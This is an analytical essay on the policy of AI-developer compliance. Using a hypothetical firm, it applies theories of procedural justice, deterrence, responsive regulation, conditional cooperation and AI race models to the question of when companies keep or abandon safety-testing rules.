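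Braithwaite thinks that disengaged people are much harder to win back than resistant ones. People who resist want the authority to behave differently, so they tell it what to fix. People who disengage question its right to make demands on them. They don't explain what drove them away, and pressing them may alienate them further. She compares them to teenagers who drop out and abuse drugs, whom parents find harder to reach than those who rebel by stealing or fighting. In her research on nursing homes, compliance improved among resistant managers whose inspectors were cooperative, but worsened among disengaged managers whatever the inspectors did.

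The agency should therefore worry less about a developer that sends angry letters than about one that has stopped writing. But silence is hard to interpret, because companies that have capitulated or are content are also quiet. The agency could find out more by asking for something the law doesn't require, such as comments on a draft standard, since committed and resistant companies would both have plenty to say.

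Resistance can also turn into disengagement. Braithwaite describes a 2005 Australian television interview with a Muslim cleric who first objected to how police had carried out a series of anti-terrorism raids. Under repeated questioning, his criticism moved from that one decision to the whole system, and he ended by speaking of injustice as a sickness that could destroy a society. Braithwaite warns that authorities often fail to tell the two kinds of defiance apart and so suppress legitimate protest. An agency that treats every complaint from Tarn as bad faith could make the same mistake.

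### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways customers and members respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them put off leaving and try complaining for longer.

Hirschman noticed that the Nigerian railways went on performing badly even though their customers could switch to trucks. Economists usually expect a bad organisation to improve when its customers can leave. But the railways lost their best critics, because the customers who would have complained loudest were the first to switch. Losing these customers' business also put little pressure on the railways, which could count on public money.

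Complaint is most likely to keep an actor inside a regime when it has a reasonable chance of success and leaving is possible but expensive. Suppose Tarn could avoid a $200 million test by spending $120 million to move its laboratory abroad before the next release, a net gain of $80 million. If it stays and persuades the government to halve the test, it saves $100 million. For that release alone, Tarn should stay and complain if its chance of success is above 80%. If moving costs $170 million, the net gain from leaving falls to $30 million, and any chance above 30% is enough. Loyalty has the same effect as a higher moving cost, since managers who feel attached to their country will accept worse odds.

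If moving costs more than $200 million, Tarn will stay whatever happens, but the government will know that Tarn can't leave and will have less reason to listen to it. Hirschman thought that voice was more effective when backed by the threat of exit, as long as exit wasn't so easy that nobody bothered to complain. Voluntary AI commitments have the opposite weakness, because they are so easy to leave. A government that wants signatories to argue with it has to convince them that arguing can change something.

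Hirschman's scheme fits disengagement poorly, since a disengaged company neither leaves nor complains.

### The same test with an exemption

To see how the papers differ, suppose that Tarn's two-month test applies to every developer in its country. In the second year, the agency exempts Scree, a domestic company that competes with Tarn for engineers and prestige but sells to different customers. Tarn's test still takes two months and costs $200 million, so only the fairness of the arrangement has changed.

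The agency might hold a hearing at which Tarn argues against the exemption, then grant it and publish its reasons. Or it might announce the exemption late on a Friday without giving reasons. None of the four authors wrote about AI developers, so what follows is an inference from their work.

Tyler's research suggests that Tarn would mostly keep complying after the open decision, even though it lost the argument. After the unexplained decision, its managers would feel less obliged to obey and might cut corners where the testers can't see. Managers who think an untested release is morally wrong would avoid one in either case.

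Sherman's theory applies only once the agency has punished someone. If the agency later fines Tarn for delivering a model late, Tarn is likely to think the fine unfair, since Scree doesn't have to deliver its models at all. Whether Tarn then becomes defiant depends on its ties to the agency and on whether its managers admit that they did anything wrong.

Braithwaite would expect resistance first, through letters, appeals and perhaps a lawsuit. If the agency answered and corrected its mistake, compliance could recover. If it ignored the complaints, some managers would stop caring about the test, while others would look for loopholes, for instance by reorganising a division so that it qualified for Scree's exemption.

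From Hirschman's point of view, the exemption also weakens the complaints, because Scree no longer has a reason to join in. If Scree had the best lobbyists in the industry, the agency has lost its most effective critic without improving the test. The remaining companies may decide that complaining is hopeless and start looking for offices abroad.

The example can also help distinguish the unfairness explanation from the others. Tarn's costs and the fine haven't changed, so neither the penalties explanation nor strain theory in its simplest form predicts a change in Tarn's compliance, though Agnew would say the injustice makes the same burden harder to bear. The rivals explanation predicts that Tarn will comply less after any exemption, because Scree has stopped bearing its share. If Tarn kept complying after the open decision but not after the unexplained one, that would be evidence that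 procedure matters in itself.

Lenient enforcement can create a similar grievance. When Australia introduced a goods and services tax in 2000, the tax office spent two years on advice and education, and penalised only deliberate avoidance. Some of Braithwaite's findings suggest that part of the public thought the office had become too lenient. A developer that waited its full two months could feel the same about an agency that forgave every developer that didn't.

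### Correlation and cause

The main criticism of this research is that most of it shows only a correlation. People who think the authorities are fair also obey more, but, as with strain, the behaviour may come before the belief. Someone who enjoys breaking the law may come to see the police as unfair because they keep stopping him. A third factor may also cause both. Bouffard and Piquero cite evidence that people with little self-control are more likely to think penalties unfair, and such people probably break more laws anyway. Companies also have as much reason to exaggerate unfairness as to exaggerate strain.

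In 2017 Nagin and Telep made this criticism of research on policing. Tyler largely agreed that experiments on the police were scarce, but argued that experiments in other settings were strong enough to justify reform. He also cites a study in which people who felt that the police had treated them fairly in an encounter were more likely to obey the law over the next six months, when officers were mostly not around to watch them. The treatment at least came before the behaviour, but the officers weren't assigned at random to be fair or unfair, and calmer people may have received better treatment.

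Randomised trials avoid that problem, and their results are mixed. In Queensland, Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) had police follow a script based on fair treatment at randomly selected roadside breath tests, and the drivers who heard it thought better of the police. MacQueen and Bradford (2015) ran a similar trial in Scotland, and drivers there became less satisfied with the police. Both trials measured drivers' opinions, which matter less to a regulator than their later behaviour.

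In a later trial that also measured crime, Weisburd and colleagues (2022) trained officers in fair treatment and sent them to patrol high-crime areas intensively. Recorded crime fell by about 14% compared with areas where officers patrolled without the training, and residents were less likely to say that the police harassed people. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reports that crime fell and that the police gained legitimacy, but residents' ratings of police legitimacy didn't differ significantly between the two groups of areas. Fairer policing seems to have reduced crime there, though perhaps not in the way Tyler's theory describes.

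Researchers draw different conclusions from this evidence. A thesis by Posch finds that most of the causal evidence fits Tyler's theory, and that a sense of duty to obey links fair treatment to compliance. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) see encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes and that community policing with elements of fair treatment improves public opinion of the police. They remain sceptical that fair treatment reduces serious crime against people and property, but still recommend it because it has value whether or not it prevents crime.

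*The limits of procedural justice* argues that researchers probably overstate how far fair treatment can replace coercion. The Weisburd trial can't settle this, because both groups of areas had intensive patrols and only the training differed. Its result gives reason to expect that fair hearings would make an inspection regime for AI developers work better, but not that a government could do without inspectors.

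## The third view: compliance lasts while breaking the rule costs more

A developer can think a rule is fair and affordable and still break it because the reward is large. Under the penalties explanation, this temptation is the normal case. Governments can also act on this explanation fairly directly, because setting fines and hiring inspectors is easier than changing what managers resent.

### When a violation pays

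The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and resources. In his account, offenders want the same things as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker suggested that a useful theory of crime could therefore do without a special account of anomie, such as Merton's. He meant his analysis to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery, so it needs less adapting to companies than a theory of how anger leads teenagers to offend.

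If a company cares only about its average profit, it complies when:

gain from violating < probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

Tarn might consider releasing a model after only one of its two months of testing. Suppose, with illustrative figures throughout, that a month's delay costs it $100 million. If the fine is $1 million, Tarn comes out $99 million ahead by releasing early, even if it is certain to be caught, so hiring more inspectors would make no difference. If the fine is instead 3% of Tarn's $50 billion turnover, or $1.5 billion, Tarn complies as long as the chance of being fined is above about 6.7% ($100 million divided by $1.5 billion).

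That target is harder to reach than it sounds, because several things have to happen before a company pays. If inspectors notice 40% of early releases, can prove half of those, and the agency imposes the full fine in a third of the proven cases, a company that releases early has a 6.7% chance of paying the full fine. At those odds, even a $1.5 billion fine would leave Tarn almost indifferent between complying and cheating.

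In this calculation, a $1.5 billion fine with a 6.7% chance deters as well as a $200 million fine with a 50% chance. Some economists have concluded that a government could save money by raising fines and employing fewer inspectors. For AI, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest instead that better monitoring may be worth more than higher statutory penalties, citing research on crime which found that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. Becker mentioned that people with experience of the courts commonly believed this too, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained it.

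Fines also have a practical limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. This limit matters most for violations that are hard to detect. An agency can easily tell whether Tarn submitted a model for review, but it will struggle to tell whether Tarn first switched off the model's most worrying functions. If the chance of a penalty for switching them off is 2%, the fine has to exceed $5 billion, or 10% of Tarn's turnover, to outweigh a gain of $100 million.

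### Costs beyond the fine

A company that breaks a rule may also lose customers and face lawsuits, and these losses can be much larger than the fine. Suppose the fine is $1 million and Tarn has a 10% chance of being caught, so the expected fine is $100,000. If being caught would also cost Tarn $500 million in lost contracts, that adds $50 million to the expected cost. Releasing the model early might also raise the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. If an accident led to $3 billion in damages, that would add another $60 million. The total expected cost is about $110 million, almost none of it from the fine, so Tarn should wait.

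Civil liability has the advantage that it doesn't depend on an inspector noticing the violation, but somebody has to sue. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that people may be unable to afford a lawyer, or may each lose too little to justify a case even when the total harm is large. A developer therefore has less reason to fear a lawsuit when it slightly harms a million users than when it harms one hospital with a good legal department.

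Damage to a company's reputation is harder to estimate because it depends on whether customers care. A bank might drop Tarn after a safety scandal, while a teenager using Tarn's chatbot might never hear about the scandal.

Personal liability instead penalizes the people who make the decision. Tarn's shareholders would pay a corporate fine, but the manager who orders the early release might collect a bonus and move to another company before the fine arrives. So a fine large enough to deter the company may not deter the manager. A small chance of prison could deter the manager more. American pollution law uses both kinds of penalty. Paper mills pay fines for discharging too much, but employees who deliberately falsify the discharge reports can go to jail. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, consider the threat of jail a strong incentive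 to report truthfully.

A company that expects to deal with the same regulator for years must also consider how the regulator will treat it next time. This may help to explain why most firms seem to comply even though the penalties are limited, which Gray and Shadbegian (2005) call the puzzle of "excessive" compliance. Some researchers attribute this to social norms and company culture. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation based on self-interest. If the regulator watches past offenders much more closely than firms with good records, even a modest fine can deter because closer scrutiny follows it. If one early release meant four-month tests for Tarn's next two models, Tarn would lose an extra $400 million, far more than it gained.

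### Why deterrence can weaken

Under the penalties explanation, compliance lasts only while the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule, and both can change without anyone amending the rule. The table shows how they might change for Tarn if the legislature fixes the penalty at $1.5 billion.

| Year | Gain from early release | Chance of penalty | Expected penalty | Tarn's cheaper option |
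|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 20% | $300 million | Comply |
| 3 | $150 million | 14% | $210 million | Comply |
| 5 | $200 million | 8% | $120 million | Violate |

Tarn's managers could hold the same opinion of the rule throughout. Tarn's record would still be perfect in the third year, although the margin had shrunk from $200 million to $60 million. Compliance across an industry would decline more gradually, because companies gain different amounts from breaking the rule and would start breaking it at different times. On this view, compliance can also recover quickly. If the government hired enough inspectors to restore the 20% chance, Tarn would go back to waiting, whereas an aggrieved company might not.

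The gain from breaking the rule grows when a new model becomes more valuable. The chance of a penalty falls when agencies lose inspectors, or when companies and their products multiply faster than inspectors do. In American examples collected by Shimshack and Ward, criminal tax prosecutions fell by more than half between 1992 and 2002, and workplace safety inspections fell by more than half between their mid-1980s peak and 2000. In *Written Testimony prepared for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, Shimshack (2019) said that the resources of state and local environmental agencies had not kept up with the size and complexity of what they regulate.

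A legislature can tie the penalty to turnover so that it grows with the company. But this does little to deter a young developer. A company with a turnover of $1 billion and a model as good as Tarn's would face a fine of only $30 million, which it might be willing to pay to reach the market a month early.

High compliance can weaken enforcement. Polyak and Zdyrski (2026), in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives*, modelled drug companies, regulators and public scrutiny as three populations that change their behaviour in response to one another. Regulators in the model benefit from inspecting only when they catch someone, so they inspect less when nearly every company complies. Companies then start cutting corners, which makes inspection worthwhile again. Without public scrutiny, this cycle repeats indefinitely. An AI agency that found no violations for three years might have trouble defending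 its budget for the same reason.

The model also includes the red tape that inspections impose on compliant companies. If the red tape costs them more than the subsidies they receive and the fines they avoid, further inspection reduces compliance. Polyak and Zdyrski fitted the model to an index of compliance in the American drug industry, which fell from 0.85 in 2016 to 0.60 in 2020. They built the index from recalls, warning letters and audit results, using weights they chose themselves, and estimated eight constants from only eight observations over time. The cycle is a plausible mechanism, but the fit is weak evidence that it caused the decline.

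### Evidence from paper mills

Shimshack and Ward's main study followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills reported their discharges every month, so the researchers could observe violations whether or not an inspector had visited. They found that an additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the one fined. Shimshack and Ward infer that all of them learned from the fine that the regulator was willing to punish.

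Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had a much smaller effect than an extra fine. Mills may have feared inspections less because they were fairly predictable. Inspectors had to discuss their plan with the mill's managers beforehand, and the rules prohibited purely random visits.

The mills might have reported less pollution after a fine without polluting less. To check, the researchers compared what mills reported when an inspector was there and at other times, and found no significant difference. This makes widespread lying less likely, though a mill could have cut its pollution just for the visit. The result also comes from an industry that already complied well, with just over 2% of plants in violation in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction means a fall to less than 1%.

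If AI developers learned from each other's fines in the same way, a regulator could deter the whole industry with a few cases. There are so few frontier developers that all of them would hear of a fine within hours. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that well-publicised enforcement may matter more for the impression it creates than for its effect on the offender. But each mill measured its discharges against a numerical limit, and nobody has an equally simple way to measure whether a developer has hidden a model's abilities from its testers.

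Broader research on pollution agrees with the mill study. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed studies mainly about the United States and reported that inspections and enforcement consistently reduced later violations, both at the targeted firm and at other facilities, and significantly reduced emissions. In his testimony, Shimshack added that inspections and fines can lead plants to cut pollution further than the law requires. He also warned of "enforcement leakage", in which stricter enforcement in one state encourages competitors in other states to produce and pollute more.

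*Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a review that also draws on tax and workplace safety, concludes that enforcement has important deterrent effects but can't fully explain how companies behave. Companies may also have other motives for complying.

### Why the larger reviews are less encouraging

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, found much weaker effects for corporate crime as a whole. The review identified 265 eligible studies, many of which lacked the necessary data, and calculated 159 effect sizes. The studies covered offences from price-fixing to pollution, and some measured what people said they would do in a hypothetical situation.

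The reviewers averaged the results separately for each type of measure:

| Measure | Result for companies |
|---|---|
| New or changed laws | Small deterrent effect, of borderline statistical significance |
| Punishments such as fines and prosecutions | No significant effect |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections and agency budgets | Contradictory: strong deterrence in some studies, none in others |
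| Several measures combined | Small but significant deterrent effect |

Only the combined measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. Even for these, the average correlation for companies was about 0.11, based on six effect sizes, which means differences in enforcement accounted for little more than 1% of the differences in offending. Studies with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence, so some of the apparent benefit may come from poor methods.

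*What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies, found that regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, though not in every type of study. Combined measures again worked best. John Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, called such an assessment long overdue. He praised the number of useful studies the team had found, but noted the studies' limits for most of the tests.

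These findings seem to conflict with Gray and Shimshack's, but the two groups were partly measuring different things. Most of the corporate crime studies compared companies at a single time. Regulators often inspect companies they already suspect, so the companies inspected most often can have more violations even if inspections work. Shimshack and Ward avoided much of this problem by following the same mills and looking at what happened after a fine. Pooling also hides differences between offences, since a measure that stops a mill from polluting may do nothing about a secret price-fixing agreement.

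The pollution evidence is therefore a better guide to rules that an AI regulator can check regularly, such as a testing period before release, and the corporate crime reviews are a better guide to concealed violations. Those reviews give little reason to think that higher fines alone would prevent such violations.

### Persuasion before punishment

Combined measures may do better because companies comply for different reasons. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made this the basis of *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Punishing every company at its first mistake risks provoking defiance in those that would have cooperated, but if a regulator relies on persuasion alone, companies that comply only when it serves their interests will take advantage. Since the regulator usually can't tell which kind of company it is dealing with, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend starting with persuasion and escalating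 only if it fails.

They picture the available responses as a pyramid, with the mildest and most frequently used at the bottom. If Tarn released a model after three weeks of testing, the agency might proceed as follows:

1. It discusses the release with Tarn, hears its explanation and agrees on a plan to prevent a repeat.
2. If Tarn breaks the plan, it issues a formal warning.
3. After another early release, it imposes a $50 million fine.
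4. If that fails, it fines Tarn 3% of turnover.
5. As a last resort, it bars Tarn from releasing models.

When Tarn starts complying again, the agency returns to milder measures. The severe penalties matter even if the agency never uses them, because Tarn knows that continued resistance leads to them. This deterrent gives Tarn a reason to take the early conversations seriously. Those conversations also make later penalties easier to accept as fair, since Tarn has had a hearing and several chances to change course.

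Simpson and colleagues say their finding on combined measures is consistent with the pyramid, but that there are too few studies to test it thoroughly. A regulator can combine inspections, advice and fines without escalating in the pyramid's order. Shimshack's testimony supports part of the idea. He reads the evidence as showing that voluntary programmes and advice can help when they accompany inspections and fines, but not when they replace them. The mill study gives less support to the pyramid's lower levels, because formal warnings and orders had no detectable effect of their own at the mills.

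Frontier AI presents two further difficulties. A paper mill reports every month, so a regulator can go through all the stages within a year. If Tarn releases one major model a year, it could commit four violations over four years before the agency reached the final stage. And if Tarn publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, the agency can't undo the release by punishing Tarn more severely next time. A regulator could still use persuasion for late paperwork and start at a much later stage for violations that might cause irreversible harm.

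The final stage also has to be believable. If the government depends on Tarn's models for defence, Tarn may doubt that any agency would shut it out of the market. Without a believable threat at the top of the pyramid, regulators have little more than persuasion and a fine that Tarn may be able to afford.

### When companies treat fines as prices

A small fine may increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay after closing time when parents arrived late. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose significantly and didn't come back down when the centres dropped the fine.

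One explanation is that, once there was a fine, parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could regard the extra time as a service they had paid for. Another is that parents hadn't known how the centre would react if they were late too often, and the fine showed them that the worst consequence was a small charge.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. In *Is a Fine Still a Price*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Participants expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and showed no sign of the change in moral attitudes that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. This doesn't refute the original study, because people may misjudge what they would do on a busy afternoon, but it suggests the effect depends on the circumstances.

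The guilt explanation only partly applies to companies, because a company's engineers and managers can feel guilt but the company itself can't. If Tarn's safety team has always blocked early releases because it thinks they're wrong, a $1 million fine could weaken its position. The finance department could budget $1 million for the fine and ask why the safety team wants to give up $100 million to avoid paying it.

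The information explanation applies more easily to AI regulation. Tarn may comply for years because it doesn't know how the government would react to a violation and fears a severe response. A first fine of $1 million would show Tarn that the response is milder than it feared, whereas the paper mills learned from their fines that the regulator was serious. The size of the first penalty may therefore matter a great deal, especially because rival developers will be watching.

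This doesn't mean that fines generally backfire on companies. The mills complied more after a fine, and the day-care study tested only a small charge. A fine works as a price when the offender can pay it, keep the benefit and do the same again next month. An agency can prevent that by fining Tarn and also making it withdraw the untested model, finish the two months and hand over whatever it earned in the meantime, so that Tarn keeps no benefit from breaking the rule.

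## The fourth view: compliance lasts only while rivals comply

A government can fine only the companies under its jurisdiction. If a foreign rival is allowed to release its models untested, Tarn's managers could conclude that their two-month wait loses them sales without making anyone safer. On this view, they would accept the wait if enough competitors did too. Economists call this attitude conditional cooperation.

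### The assurance problem

Suppose Tarn has a six-month lead over its only serious rival, and each month of that lead is worth $100 million. If both companies wait for the tests, Tarn keeps its lead and earns $600 million. If only Tarn waits, its lead shrinks to four months and it earns $400 million. If neither waits, Tarn keeps its lead but earns only $500 million, because some customers distrust untested models. If only Tarn skips the tests, its lead grows to eight months, worth $800 million, but it loses $250 million because cautious customers switch to the rival's tested model. That leaves it with $550 million.

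| | Rival waits | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn waits | $600 million | $400 million |
| Tarn skips the tests | $550 million | $500 million |

Tarn does best by doing whatever its rival does. If the rival faces similar payoffs, each company would gladly wait as long as it was confident that the other would too. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. With these figures, Tarn should wait only if it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to wait. A false rumour could therefore end compliance even if neither company wanted to cheat. A government could restore compliance by proving the rumour false, without fining anyone.

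The problem gets harder if few customers care about testing. Suppose that skipping the tests while its rival waits costs Tarn only $50 million in lost customers, so that it earns $750 million. Tarn now earns more by skipping, whatever the rival does. If the rival is in the same position, they face a prisoner's dilemma: both skip, and Tarn earns $500 million instead of the $600 million it would have earned if both had waited. Tarn would skip even with proof that its rival was waiting, because that is when it gains most from skipping.

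People disagree about which of these situations AI developers are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability). That case treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing sacrifices safety for speed, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, a cautious developer gives up less than it fears. But two companies that wrongly think they are in a prisoner's dilemma will still race, because managers act on the payoffs they expect.

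### Levi's contingent consent

Governments have long faced this problem when they ask citizens for taxes or military service. In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), which covers more than two hundred years of military service policy in six democracies, the political scientist Margaret Levi argues that citizens are more likely to comply when they think the government acts fairly and believe that other citizens are doing their share. In the chapter "The Contingencies of Consent," she adds that people who would otherwise comply become less willing when they discover that others aren't contributing.

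Levi calls this attitude contingent consent when the government asks for something voluntary, such as enlisting. She calls it quasi-voluntary compliance when the law requires the contribution, as with taxes, and people make it because they trust the government and feel obligated. An AI company that signs a pledge is like someone who enlists, and one that obeys a testing law without much fear of inspectors is like someone who willingly pays taxes.

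Whether others comply is only one of the conditions for compliance. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers in the world wars, while French speakers resisted. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, explains that French speakers thought the government had broken its promises on bilingual education, worried that they would receive orders only in English, and questioned whether it had the right to conscript them when nobody had invaded Canada. Proof that all English speakers had enlisted would not have resolved any of these complaints.

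Levi distinguishes trustworthy governments, which keep their promises, act fairly and can punish free riders, from legitimate ones, whose power rests on principles that people widely accept. She expects citizens to respond in three ways:

- If they consider the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate, they comply only under coercion.
- If they consider it trustworthy, they comply as long as they believe it will make free riders comply.
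- If they consider it both trustworthy and legitimate, they comply without coercion and without assurance about others.

The rivals explanation doesn't cover the last case, because a developer that fully accepted the government's right to regulate AI would keep testing after a competitor stopped. The middle case seems more likely for a company under commercial pressure, and in that case the foreign rival is a serious problem. Tarn's government may be trustworthy and still unable to promise anything about what a company in another country will do. States that sign treaties have the same difficulty with each other.

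This evidence comes mostly from history, where many things change at once. Levi considers it overwhelmingly difficult to vary these conditions and observe how citizens respond. A survey study in Africa by Levi, Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler found support for a link between trustworthy government and compliance, but it measured people's stated willingness to pay taxes, not whether they paid.

### When future rounds keep companies honest

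Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a company may comply if it expects to face the same rival again. Game theorists model this as two players repeating the game. Each period, a player earns R if both comply, P if both cheat, and T (the temptation) if it cheats while the other complies, where T > R > P. Suppose each player complies until it sees the other cheat, and then cheats forever.

The players also need a weight, d, for how much a payoff in the next period counts compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1. Complying forever is worth:

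R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

Cheating brings T once and P in every later period, which is worth:

T + dP / (1 − d)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later period, so d must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. If T rises to 9, the cheat gains 6 now but still loses only 2 in each later period, so d must be at least 6/8, or 0.75.

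Slow detection has a similar effect. If the rival discovers the cheating only after two periods, the cheater collects T twice. The condition then applies to d² instead of d, so in the first case d must be at least the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. With both the larger temptation and slow detection, d must be at least about 0.87.

The weight d depends on patience and on how likely it is that there will be a next period. Suppose Tarn's managers are almost perfectly patient, but see a 30% chance that the competition will end before the next release because one company has pulled too far ahead. Then d is at most 0.7. Tarn would comply in the first case, but not when the temptation is larger. With slow detection, d would fall just short of what compliance requires.

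A larger market endangers compliance if the extra money goes mainly to whoever is first. If T, R and P all double, the minimum stays the same. Compliance should also last longer for rules that rivals can see each other keep. Everyone notices when a company releases a model early, but a training run above a compute cap might stay hidden for several periods. Fear of an all-out race also helps compliance last. If both companies expected mutual cheating to end in losses, with P = −3 instead of 1, the minimum in the first case would fall to 0.25.

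This reasoning conflicts with the strain explanation's advice to put an end date on heavy burdens. If a compute cap expires on a known date, and the only punishment for cheating is that the rival stops complying too, nothing deters cheating in the last period. Because both companies expect cheating then, they have no future compliance to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A scheduled review that might extend the cap would give the companies some hope of relief without telling them which period is the last.

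Even when the condition is met, compliance may not last, because two patient companies that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat. Punishing a rival forever is risky, because a single false alarm would end compliance for good. If Tarn instead retaliated for a year and then returned to testing, the arrangement could survive a mistake, but the threat would deter less. A trusted inspector who can tell a real violation from a rumour makes it safer to threaten a severe response.

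In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that repetition can't sustain cooperation in AI development because it requires patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions. These requirements are too strict. In the example, a sufficiently patient company complies even if its rival takes two periods to notice cheating, and a good chance of another period can be enough. But all three conditions do seem to hold less well in AI than in most industries.

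### Experiments with groups of people

The calculation assumes that players care only about their own payoffs. Economists have tested this assumption with the public-goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group receives 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets back only 0.4. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends up with 44.

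Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

- Half of them (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more.
- Another 13, about 30%, were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did.
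- Six (14%) roughly matched the others up to about half of the tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.
- The remaining three followed none of these patterns.

In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) combined data from 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and found that conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern.

When groups play a public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually fall round by round. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 such experiments. Players first contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens on average, but in the final round 73% gave nothing.

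A few free riders can cause this decline even if nobody else becomes more selfish. For example, a group might have three players who always match the average contribution of the other members in the previous round, and a fourth who never contributes. If the three start by giving 10 tokens each, they see that the others gave an average of 6.7 and give that amount in the next round. In the two rounds after that, they give 4.4 and then 3. Contributions in real groups may decline faster, because only four of the 22 conditional cooperators in Zurich matched the others exactly, and most of the rest tended to give less.

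Fehr and Gächter then let players punish each other. After each round, players saw what every member of their group had contributed and could pay to reduce another player's income. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. A total of 112 students took part, playing ten rounds with punishment and ten without. These were the average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

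| | All rounds, no punishment | Final round, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Players punished free riders even when they were very unlikely to meet them again, and punished them more heavily the further their contributions fell below the others' average. When the researchers introduced punishment after ten rounds without it, contributions rose immediately. This suggests that even after most compliance with a regime has been lost, it can recover quickly once free riders are punished.

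AI developers would find it harder to discipline each other in this way. The students knew what everyone had contributed, but Tarn can't see inside its rival's laboratory, and it can't pay a small fee to take away a tenth of the rival's revenue. The experiments therefore support an outside inspector with real penalties more than letting the industry police itself.

A company can behave like a conditional cooperator for purely commercial reasons, because a rival's early release shortens the company's lead. This is true whether or not a company can dislike being exploited, as the students apparently did.

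### An experiment on an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) came closer to the AI case. It analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone further won a large prize, but a winner that had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of losing everything rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

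The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In further analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had just played safe and was level with the opponent, the odds were about 1.8 times as high.

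The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices when both players had just played safe, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the pattern changed for players who had just made an unsafe choice. All of these results came from searching the data after the original predictions failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment. Two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones, so pairs had less reason to stay safe together than they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

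Still, the experiment fits the rivals explanation somewhat better than the penalties explanation. Raising the maximum risk of losing everything from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, while the opponent's last move did.

### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

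If the teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves, each chooses a safety level of:

μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, and e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If e falls to 0.5, the risk is zero for two teams but still 60% for five.

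More information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, and stays at 67% if they also learn each other's. Teams cut corners to catch up when they know they are weak, or to stay ahead when they know a rival is close.

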